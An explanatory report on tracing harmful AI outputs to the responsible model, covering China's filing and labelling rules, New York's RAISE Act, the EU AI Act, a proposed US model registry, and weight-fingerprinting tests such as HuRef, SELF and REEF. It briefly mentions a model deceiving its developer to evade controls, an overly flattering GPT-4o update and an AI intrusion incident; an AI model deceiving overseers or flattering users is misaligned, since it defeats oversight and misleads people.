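Since September 2025, Chinese rules have provided a second way to trace an output to a company. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) explains that providers must mark AI-generated content with a visible or audible notice and embed a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a number for the piece of content.

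For a picture or a recording, the label inside the file could work better than the number on the product. Somebody who receives a faked voice message may not know which app made it, and so wouldn't know which product page to check. The label also numbers the individual item, so a provider that kept suitable logs could match it to an account, a time and perhaps a model version, none of which appears in a filing entry.

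The label names a provider, though, so finding the model still depends on that provider's records. The label is also easy to lose, because neither a screenshot nor text pasted into a message carries the original file's metadata. Anyone acting in bad faith can delete the label or insert another company's code. The patient in the methotrexate case would probably have had no file to inspect.

Officials check for the hidden labels. In September 2026 the CAC published ten enforcement cases, which Xinhua reprinted as *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). In one case, a Sichuan company's mini-program (a small app that runs inside WeChat) offered AI chat and image generation without visible labels, and its files lacked the provider's name or code and the content number. The company had also skipped a required security assessment, and the authorities ordered the mini-program offline.

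Much of the enforcement has targeted people who post content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) covers a campaign in which officials penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. Those actions may discourage people from passing off synthetic videos as real, but they don't show how often a label lasts long enough to identify the tool that made the content.

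### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about whether the CAC is registering models or licensing them, and Bit Wise compares two of their views. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI companies were "merely required to register their security assessment filings" with local offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2022 study of the algorithm registry, thought that officials had come to treat the process "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

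Sheehan's description of the full filing is more accurate than Zhang's. Officials test the service before the public can use it, and they issue a number only if it passes. Companies that launch without permission can lose their distribution channels. In July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, telling developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China (Xie and Zhao, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). Zhang's description fits the old algorithm filing much better, since the ten-day deadline for that filing began only after launch. His description may also fit some of the lighter registrations.

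The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how often officials reject a model. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China and estimated that about 45% had completed the filing. But that figure is weak evidence of the rejection rate, because 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public.

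The dispute affects how much an investigator can expect from the system. A licensing authority gives businesses a strong reason to file, and it can demand documents and test accounts that a simple registry couldn't. But it collects what it needs for its own decision, which in this case is mostly about content.

The 2023 measures require generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected the official tests to focus on content security, and the blocked keywords and test questions that companies submit support this expectation. A regulator with that aim needs to know which company to contact when a chatbot produces something forbidden, which the filing system provides. It has much less need to know which training run produced a given set of weights. But a chatbot that refuses every banned political question can still tell a patient to take a weekly drug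 daily, and the documents submitted for its review may contain nothing about doses.

### Enforcement and reach

The number helps only if products display it, and officials have been putting pressure on those that don't. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI, with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is far more than the number of products on the official list, but the campaign also covered weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, and the published total doesn't show how many products were unfiled.

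The campaign's second phase turned to harmful content. Yangcheng Pai, in *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), reports that officials removed 5.61 million items and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The newspaper gives these as totals for the whole campaign, but they probably cover only the second phase, because the first phase alone removed more than six million items.

App stores may do more for tracing than these sweeps, because they can check a product before anyone uses it. Huawei added a special review of filings and labels to its store during the campaign. A store can confirm that a filing number exists and belongs to the right company, but it would need evidence from the app's operator, the model's developer or the model itself to find out whether the app calls the filed model.

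Zhu and Lü describe one product that inspectors caught in this way. The company had built a question-answering feature on a filed model's API and assumed that the developer's filing covered it. Local officials disagreed and made it comply. In another of the September cases, a Jiangsu company received a warning for running two websites as "API relay stations", which passed users' questions to several companies' models without the required security assessment. Relays like these make tracing especially hard because a single page may send consecutive questions to different models, and a displayed name can't show which of them answered.

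In these accounts, officials check whether products have completed the procedures. That is easier than starting with a harmful output and using its filing number to find the model, which none of the accounts describes. Officials may not need the number to find the operator, because China has separate, older record-keeping rules for websites and apps. The number's particular contribution is the link to the model. The CAC's published examples don't test that link, though officials may have used it privately to trace harmful outputs.

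The 2023 measures also leave deliberate gaps, since they apply only to services for the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, point out that the CAC added this exclusion after public comment on the first draft, which considerably eased the burden on developers. Such an exclusion would cover the internal test runs behind the Hugging Face and AISI incidents.

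It is less clear whether the filing requirement applies to products for business customers. Sabio says that closed services for companies must be assessed case by case, and Bit Wise heard that officials had applied the filing to some products intended only for businesses. The system does cover models that run on phones. The CAC announced seven such filings in July 2026, including Apple's and Samsung's. These entries are useful because such models may leave no log with any provider.

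The display rule doesn't apply outside mainland China. A Chinese company can offer a model abroad without filing it under these measures, and someone overseas who builds a chatbot on a Chinese model's downloaded weights doesn't have to show where the weights came from.

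## What do registries outside China record, and what would the proposals add?

New York's new registry lists companies, and the EU's planned database lists AI systems with particular uses. Neither jurisdiction makes a chatbot display an official number for the model behind it, which China requires. The most detailed design for a registry of models is still a proposal.

### The case for a national registry

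Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wrote that policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them about their models. They wanted governments to start by finding out who was training the largest models. Regulation in other fields often starts with registration. Companies, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens all have to register.

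Under their plan, developers would register large models above a threshold slightly higher than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would probably ask for proof of registration.

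These details would help an official judge what a model can do or whether exporting it breaks the law. They would be less useful for identifying a model. Two releases from one lab can share a size, a training method and most of their data, and the plan includes neither version numbers nor lineage.

Hadfield and colleagues wrote that registration need not bring any other duties, which would distinguish it from a licence. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a developer that deceived the registry would at least lose its registration, and nobody could legally use an unregistered model, so the model would be off the market. But the government could do this only because of a bad disclosure, whereas Chinese officials can hold back a model that fails their tests.

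### From the idea to a list of fields

In 2024 Hadfield worked out a fuller design with McKernon and colleagues. A developer would have to register a model that passed any of several thresholds: 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, 10^14 tokens (small pieces of text or other data) of training data, or 10^12 weights in active use while the model runs. The computing threshold would fall to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons or hacking, or shown to make such work easier. The thresholds exclude every model deployed before 2024.

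Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, whether through an API or by download. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, which would give regulators more time, but developers would then have to describe unfinished models, including many they would never release. With the later deadline, unreleased models, such as OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face intrusion, would have no entry. McKernon and colleagues accept that models can cause harm before release, and say governments should eventually monitor them during development.

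An entry would start with the company's legal and trading names, registration number, address and contacts, including one for emergencies. For the model, the developer would give a family name, a unique name for each version, the release date and whether the version was still on the market. It would also report:

- the model's size and training computation, each to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%
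- the kinds of data used, but not where they came from
- the licence, and which parts of the model are open
- the model's main uses and its security measures
- the results of any evaluations the developer ran, and its plans for monitoring the model after release

The design therefore includes version identifiers, which China's public list lacks, but no field records the parent model, a hash of the weights or a fingerprint. The closest thing to a fingerprint is a description of the architecture (how the model's parts fit together), which must be detailed enough for an expert to distinguish the model from similar ones that perform differently. A fine-tune normally keeps its parent's architecture, though, so the description might narrow a search to a group of related models without identifying a specific one.

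The family name doesn't show a model's lineage either. Developers choose which of their models to group into a family, and they can group models they trained separately if those models have the same security requirements and open-source status. If a company built its model on someone else's, the entry wouldn't show it.

A developer that runs its model on a cloud service would have to name the provider. This could be quite useful in a trace, because investigators would then know of another company that may hold logs.

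### What a one-line entry leaves out

The families exist so that developers don't have to complete the whole form for every model. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name already covered eight models, and by 2024 it covered at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would ask for a full entry only for the most capable version on each of a few measures, such as size, training computation and amount of data.

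Suppose a lab registers a model with one trillion weights and later releases a version with 1.1 trillion. If 20% is the margin for a new submission, as McKernon and colleagues suggest, the second version is too similar to need one, provided it doesn't exceed the margin on another measure. The lab just reports its name. At 1.25 trillion weights, it would have to complete the form again. (A full entry would also fall due after a fixed period. They suggest two or three years in different places.)

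This makes sense for a government that wants to know how powerful AI is becoming, but it is poorly suited to tracing harm, because a small change to a model can cause harm. Such a registry might have recorded only the name of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, since the change in behaviour did not depend on a 20% increase in anything on the list.

Small models have the same problem. The GPT-3 family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and a shop that wants a cheap chatbot will often choose a model from the lower end. If that chatbot gives dangerous advice, investigators will find the model's name, but the evaluation results will be for a model in the same family that may be 1,400 times larger.

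Developers would also have to check their entries twice a year. They would still register new versions before release, but other changes could go unrecorded for almost six months. McKernon and colleagues rejected the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department was then proposing, arguing that these would add constant pressure but little safety information.

A registry built for tracing could instead keep a very short record of every version, with its name, release date, parent and hash. A common kind of hash is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the weights. Investigators with a copy of a model's file could compute its hash to check whether it was exactly the registered version. If the model runs on a company's own machines, the company or an inspector would have to do this for them.

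### A duty on customers

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly through customers. A business that used a model above the thresholds would have to check that the developer had registered it, and could be fined if it didn't. Banks already have a comparable duty to verify their customers' identities. They aim the proposal at companies that build models into phones, search engines and other software, because prosecuting every member of the public who uses an unregistered model would waste public money.

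The registry would let anyone search for a model and see whether its developer had registered it. The rest of the entry would be confidential. Developers could also display a stamp or a unique identifier in their products, which would give a harmed user something like China's filing number.

The customer's check could be more useful for tracing than the registry's description of the model. The pharmacy's software firm would have looked up the lab's model before building on it, so someone at the firm would have known at that point exactly which model it was. The proposal does not require the firm to keep a record of the check or to tell the registry what it was building. If it required both, the registry would link products to models.

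### New York registers companies

New York is registering developers instead of models. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large developers have until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to register.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must file a disclosure statement. The statement gives:

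- the developer's name and every name it does business under
- its main address and its offices in New York
- its owners, down to a 5% stake if the company is privately held
- three contacts for inquiries from government bodies

Developers have to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its contents change materially or the model gets a new owner. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The Act doesn't require the statement to list any models.

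DIGIT will publish the names of the developers that have filed, but not their contacts. The public will therefore get a list of large AI companies, many of them already well known. A state agency with an urgent question will have three people to contact, but it will still need to know which developer to ask about.

Developers publish model information in a separate document, the transparency report, on their own websites. They must do so when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output supported, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

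That list includes neither the model's name nor a version number. Developers will surely give a name, but one product name can cover several sets of weights over time, and the release date will distinguish them only if each has its own report. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, and an update like GPT-4o's might not qualify.

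### What a New York incident report has to contain

An incident report needs even less information. DIGIT's reporting mechanism must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could provide all four for an event like the Hugging Face intrusion without naming either of the two models involved. It could name them in the description, but the Act doesn't require it to.

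Many cases where someone needs a trace would never be reported on the form. The Act's definition covers, for example, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The methotrexate case would probably fall outside all of these.

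When an incident does qualify, the developer must report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. OpenAI took much longer than that to warn Services Australia about the Medicare breach. But the report goes to DIGIT, and the Act does not generally require the developer to tell the victim as well. The public won't learn much from the reports either, because they are exempt from the state's freedom of information law and DIGIT's annual summaries will be anonymised.

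Fine-tunes by other companies mostly fall outside the system. Under the Act, the computation behind a model includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a small company doesn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's large model, so the software firm in the methotrexate case would not have to file anything.

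New York could close some of these gaps without passing another law. DIGIT decides the form of the disclosure statement and can add reporting requirements, including what must be reported after an incident. It could ask for a list of current versions and make the version a required field in incident reports. These would be more useful together, because a version number in a report is hard to interpret if the office has no list to compare it with.

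DIGIT can also share reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then compare an incident in Ohio with one in New York, but only if the two reports identify their models in the same way.

### California and the next round of American bills

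California's SB 53 has the same gaps. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical, so both omit a version number. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists a 15-day deadline for incident reports in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York. California has no counterpart to New York's disclosure statement.

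New York legislators proposed a second version of their RAISE Act at the end of October. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, even if they have not released a product. These developers would report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and state-licensed examiners would assess their safety practices.

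The examiners could help more with tracing than another form would. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. An examiner with a legal right to see a developer's records could check which model had acted, even if the developer had never released it. How much this helped would depend on whether the examiner could see logs of past incidents as well as safety plans.

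Three federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models. None of them is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (the newsletter Transformer, December 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator would need some record of what it was approving, so the bill would probably produce a file for each model, even if nobody called the files a registry. For tracing, it would matter whether the approval covered a particular set of weights or a product name that the developer could keep updating.

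### The EU registers uses

A 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act would have required developers to register details of foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their confidential scheme with this draft. Legislators dropped the requirement from the final Act.

The final Act's database covers AI systems that count as high-risk because of their use, for example in education, recruitment or law enforcement. Providers submit their contact details, the system's trade name and any other unambiguous reference that helps to identify and trace it. They also describe the system's purpose and, briefly, its data and operating logic, and say whether it is still on the market. McKernon and colleagues described the database as mainly a contact directory, which slightly understates what it records.

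None of those fields requires the provider to name the model the system runs on, though a provider might mention it when describing how the system works. The public will be able to read most entries, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see. A pharmacy's customer service chatbot isn't among the listed uses, so it would probably have no entry.

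In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The database is unlikely to help with many traces before then.

General-purpose models come under different rules. Their developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations in training, the level at which the Act presumes it poses "systemic risk". The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. The Act doesn't specify what information the list must include about each model, so the list need not distinguish one version from another.

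More useful evidence may be in paperwork that the public can't see. McKernon and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models have to document the architecture and number of weights, and share this information with companies that build on the models. A software firm in the EU might therefore have a document from the lab describing the model inside its product. If investigators can obtain that document, they can trace the product to the lab without consulting a database.

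The Commission's incident template identifies a system better than New York's form does because it has fields for the software version and the system's number in the EU database. However, the version applies to the whole system, and a provider may update the model without changing the version number. The database field will have to stay blank if the system hasn't been registered yet.

### The four systems compared

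For China, the table covers the filing of generative AI services and the registration of applications, but not the older algorithm registry.

| | China | New York | EU | McKernon and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register | Generative AI services, and applications that call them | Large developers | High-risk AI systems, plus a separate list of models with systemic risk | Models above set thresholds, grouped into families |
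| Who must register | The company offering the service to the public | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The system's provider, and some public bodies that use it | The developer, before public release |
| Is an application linked to its model? | Yes, by a displayed name and number, though a launch number alone leads only to the application | No | No field for the model | Not in the entry, but a product may display the model's identifier |
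| Are fine-tunes covered? | Often, but with no clear threshold | Not as separate entries | Only as part of a registered system | The developer's own, usually by name alone; unclear for other companies' |
| Who can look entries up? | Anyone, in a short public version | Anyone can see developers' names; officials can see contacts | Anyone, apart from some sensitive uses | Anyone can check that a model is registered; officials see the rest |
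| Could a trace start from an entry? | Yes, from the number on a product | Only if the developer is already known | Yes, if the system is registered and its name is known | Yes, if the product displays the identifier |

China compares best in the third row. Its public entries contain less information than McKernon and colleagues propose, but a user can get from a product to its entry without knowing anything about AI. None of the four systems requires a hash of the weights or the name of a parent model as a standard public field, so an outsider could not use any of them to confirm that the model running today is the one on the register.

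Thresholds also make tracing harder. New York's rules and the McKernon design focus on the most powerful models because those could do the most damage in a single incident. A model that gives a bad answer in a pharmacy may be much too small to be covered. Lowering the threshold would include it, but would also include thousands of models that will never hurt anyone.

### Objections to a registry

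Companies and officials would both have to spend time on a registry. McKernon and colleagues worry that frequent or detailed reports would slow development, particularly if the rules extended to small firms or several countries asked for the same facts in different forms. They reply that a registry should mostly collect information developers already have, and that one country could accept another's registration. This reply is most convincing for the simplest fields, such as version name, date, parent and hash, which a developer's private version-control database can supply automatically. Somebody would have to write a description of security measures.

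The fields that help most with tracing are also among the least sensitive. Developers are protective of their training data and architectural details, so both proposals make entries confidential, and McKernon and colleagues also leave out the sources of training data. Lineage could still cause arguments, because a company that advertises its own model may not want customers to learn that it fine-tuned a competitor's. But an investigator who doesn't know this could spend weeks looking for the fault in the wrong company's model.

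Because a confidential database can be stolen, McKernon and colleagues recommend against collecting data centre locations or detailed hardware inventories. They cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records. They would still collect evaluation results, including successful attempts to get past a model's safety measures, although they list such results among the information that could help an attacker. A government could reduce this risk by keeping those results in a separate, better protected system, so that a theft from the main registry would expose only version names, hashes and company contacts, which would be of little value to a thief.

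A light registry might also lead to heavier rules. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposed registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they recommend against attaching licences or compulsory standards to it. But they list licensing, limits on who may use the most powerful models, and compulsory off switches as possible later uses, once a government has better evidence about the risks. A developer who opposes these measures has a reason to oppose the registry too. China's experience gives that developer some support, since officials there added a much more demanding procedure to a simple one. Whether this counts against a registry depends on whether the heavier rules would be justified, which the registry's records might help to settle.

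The people most likely to cause deliberate harm are also the least likely to register. Hadfield and colleagues accept this, and argue that if responsible developers register, the ones who don't will stand out and officials can examine them more closely. McKernon and colleagues add that customers can press developers to register, which should work reasonably well on a company that wants to sell its model to banks and hospitals.

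Both replies work only if somebody can tell which model is in use. A bank can ask its supplier, but police investigating a scam may have only a recording of a synthetic voice. A registry would help them only after they had identified the model by examining its weights or its answers, because until then they couldn't check whether it was registered.

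## Can a model's weights show which model it was made from?

Investigators who have a model's files can usually work out which family of models it belongs to, even without its developer's records. In the methotrexate case, the hosting company could give investigators a copy of the software firm's fine-tune to compare with the lab's published weights and with other open models. The copy would give them white-box access, which means they could examine the weights and everything the model computes while producing an answer.

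A hash would match only an unaltered copy, so investigators need a test for resemblance.

### Why fine-tuning leaves so much in place

Before base training, a developer sets the model's weights to random numbers. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with very different weights, even if they use the same design and the same training text. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a trained model and mostly makes small changes to them, since the model can already do most of what its new developer wants.

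Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, measured this by writing out all of a model's weights as one very long list and treating the list as an arrow in a space with billions of dimensions. For two such lists a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A model's weights can be represented as an arrow, and the cosine similarity between two models' arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fine-tunes of Meta's LLaMA-7B stayed close to their parent's direction, while independently trained models had a similarity of almost zero to it. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with an extra penalty that pushed its arrow away from the original direction, its performance quickly deteriorated.

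This simple comparison is fragile, though. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to six fine-tunes of Llama 2. It gave 0.9985 for one that had trained on 370 million further tokens, but only 0.0250 for one that had trained on 1.8 billion. The second model's weights probably hadn't changed that much, because another comparison of weights gave 0.9994 for the same pair. The low score may have arisen because the two lists were misaligned, as they would be if someone had added a word to the model's vocabulary.

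### A disguise, and numbers that survive it

Someone can also misalign the lists of weights on purpose. Part of each layer has thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one intermediate number, and their order is arbitrary. If a developer swaps two units along with all the weights leading into and out of them, the model gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the original's.

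A second disguise affects the attention mechanism, with which a model works out how the words in a text bear on one another. The mechanism uses a "query" matrix Q and a "key" matrix K, but only through the product QKᵀ. A developer can therefore replace Q with QC, and Kᵀ with C⁻¹Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix C:

(QC)(C⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ

Both matrices may now look nothing like the originals, but the model behaves identically. HuRef therefore compares three products in which the disguising matrices cancel out.

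Singular values offer another way round the problem. A matrix stretches space, and its singular values are the amounts by which it stretches along its main directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches one direction threefold and leaves the other alone, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a matrix with rows of about (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71). All four entries have changed, and the cosine similarity between the old and new entries is only 0.71. But the columns of the new matrix are still at right angles, and their lengths are still 3 and 1:

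√(2.12² + 2.12²) ≈ 3 and √(0.71² + 0.71²) ≈ 1

The singular values are therefore still 3 and 1. Rotating by 90 degrees would reduce the cosine similarity to zero without changing them. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns also preserves lengths and angles, so this disguise doesn't change the singular values either.

Fine-tuning does change them, but a result called Weyl's inequality limits by how much. If fine-tuning adds a matrix E to a weight matrix M, then for each singular value σᵢ

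|σᵢ(M + E) − σᵢ(M)| ≤ ‖E‖

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. If ‖E‖ were 0.1 in the small example, the new singular values would lie between 2.9 and 3.1 and between 0.9 and 1.1.

The drawback is that many different matrices share the same singular values. A test that ignores rotations is harder to fool, but it also discards information that could distinguish two models.

### Two tests built on singular values

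*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) combines both ideas. For each of a model's first eight layers, the test takes the 256 largest singular values of QKᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of QᵀK. Eigenvalues also describe how a square matrix stretches space, and the disguise with C doesn't affect those of QᵀK. The test scales each list to length 1, adds up the absolute differences between the two models' lists, and counts a total below 24 as a match.

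SELF gave distances below 21 for known relatives of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2-7B, and above 34 for ten unrelated models. Qwen's chat version was only 0.63 from its base model, while its programming version, which had extensive further training, was 20.98 away. Llemma, a mathematical model made by training Llama 2 on about 700 billion more tokens, was 12.7 from Llama 2. A model made by merging the weights of three others was about 2.1 from each of them.

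Pruning, or deleting some of a model's weights to make it smaller, came closest to defeating the test. A version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights and not retrained scored 23.25, barely inside the threshold.

On a benchmark of 65 models from seven base models, SELF classified 99.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.3% for HuRef's products. That figure slightly overstates SELF's accuracy, because Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose the threshold of 24 for its accuracy on this same benchmark. The effect is probably small, since any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%. The main failure was a model that contained only a small share of another model's weights. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes weight-based fingerprints as typically weak against merging, but this seems too pessimistic when each parent contributes a substantial share.

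In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduced a whole model to eight numbers. They use one matrix from each layer, the "gate" matrix, which controls how strongly each hidden unit contributes. They take its 128 largest singular values, divide each by their total to get shares pᵢ, and compute

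f = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The value f is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix does most of its stretching. For singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and f is about 1.75, so the matrix has more than one important direction, but the two are not equally important. Averaging f within each of eight successive groups of layers gives the eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their sets of eight numbers.

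In a first test of 29 pairs, ordinary derivatives such as chat and programming versions scored at least 0.97 and unrelated models at most 0.23. Removing six of a model's 32 layers lowered the score to 0.92, and storing the weights less precisely lowered it to 0.91 to 0.93. In a larger test of 120 pairs, using 64 singular values and a threshold of 0.9, the method found 27 of the 30 related pairs but also matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones, a false positive rate of 4.4%.

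Those false matches aren't very surprising. Squared correlation compares only the pattern of the numbers, not their size, and two unrelated models could easily have similar patterns across just eight numbers. He and colleagues have not yet tested the method on merged models.

Both tests also matched distilled models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to the models that supplied their weights. DeepSeek had made them by training Qwen and Llama models on another model's outputs, but the matches don't show that the tests can detect this kind of training. If a developer trains a model from random weights on another model's answers, the new model inherits no weights, so none of these tests should be expected to find the connection.

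### Comparing what happens inside the models

REEF, the method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, compares what two models compute instead of their weights. Investigators run the same questions, usually 200, through both models and record the activations (the intermediate numbers) at one layer. Each model produces a table with one row per question. The tables X and Y may have different widths, so investigators can't subtract one from the other. They first work out how similar each question's row is to every other question's row in the same model, which gives two square tables of the same size, A = XXᵀ and B = YYᵀ. Then they compare these with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

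HSIC(X, Y) = tr(AHBH) / (m − 1)²

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

Here m is the number of questions, H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A score near 1 means the two models treat the same questions as similar to each other. Reordering the hidden units only reorders the columns of X, which leaves A unchanged.

At the 18th layer, relatives of Llama 2 had a similarity score of 0.9973 with it, while unrelated models scored 0.2223. Zhang, Liu and colleagues still got 0.9962 for Llemma. The method also worked on models after pruning had removed up to 90% of their weights, and a merged model scored 0.94 to 0.96 against its three parents.

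These scores depend heavily on the questions. Zhang, Xu and Zheng compared Llama 2 with an unrelated model, Pythia-6.9B, and got 0.23 with the question set that REEF's developers preferred but 0.68 with a set of sentences from film reviews. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had counted scores of 0.62 and 0.67 as successes for two models whose outputs had contributed to a third. Those results may be right, because they used the preferred questions, on which unrelated models score much lower. But investigators can interpret a score of 0.65 only if they chose the questions beforehand and know how unrelated models score on them.

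Zhang, Xu and Zheng were promoting a rival to REEF, and He and colleagues, who were promoting another, also found REEF the least accurate of the three methods they compared.

### Testing for a common start

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for a match. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a resemblance at least this strong if the two models had started from independent random weights.

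The calculation uses the arbitrary order of the hidden units, the same fact that makes the first disguise possible. In a newly initialised model, every order is equally likely, and ordinary training treats all the units alike. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no reason to resemble unit 17 in an independent model, but it will still resemble unit 17 in its own fine-tune. Investigators measure how well the two models match, shuffle the units of one model T times, and count how often a shuffled copy matches at least as well:

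p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match as well) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get smaller values without endless shuffling, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and check whether the pairs preserve the original order. If there are h units and unit i has moved by dᵢ places, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

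An identical order gives r = 1, and independent models give values near 0. Even with only ten units, an unrelated model would have a one in 3.6 million chance of matching in exactly the same order, and Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units in each layer. The test converts r into a p-value and combines the results from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models that share one architecture. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including the pair of Llama 2 and Llemma. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2-70B.

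The first version of the test gives an exact p-value only when the two models have the same architecture, and it fails if someone shuffles the hidden units after fine-tuning. A second version works in both cases. In many models, each hidden unit has weights in two matrices, and anyone who reorders the units in one matrix must reorder them the same way in the other to keep the model's outputs unchanged. The second version matches one model's units to the other's twice, once using each matrix's activations, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

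This version doesn't give a guaranteed p-value, though its results for 141 independent pairs were distributed much like true p-values. It also detected the relationship after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch. It can compare single layers, and it identified the layers that Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and neither version of the test linked them. This suggests that the test would not link two labs' models simply because they were trained on the same text.

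| Test | What investigators need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Some weights from both models, and sample tokens | Similarity score |
| SELF | Query and key matrices from eight layers | Distance, with a cut-off |
| He and colleagues | Gate matrices from every layer | Similarity score |
| REEF | Both models, running on the same inputs | Similarity score |
| Zhu and colleagues, first version | Weights of two models with the same architecture | Exact p-value |
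| Zhu and colleagues, second version | Weights and activations, with any architecture | Score that behaves like a p-value |

### Parents, children and siblings

A match on any of these tests shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of the same base model will match each other just as a parent and child do. Release dates often help, but a company may have used a model privately for a year before publishing it.

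Some researchers try to work out from the models themselves which of two related models was made from the other. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) notes that an early method for finding a model's parent needed the fine-tuning data, which a developer hiding a copied model is unlikely to provide. Another method, MoTHeR, needs only the weights. It links models whose weights are close together, then infers the direction from the number of extreme weights, which tends to rise or fall steadily during a given stage of training. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that MoTHeR's very high accuracy was measured on models its developers had made for the purpose, and offers a harder collection of image models as a test.

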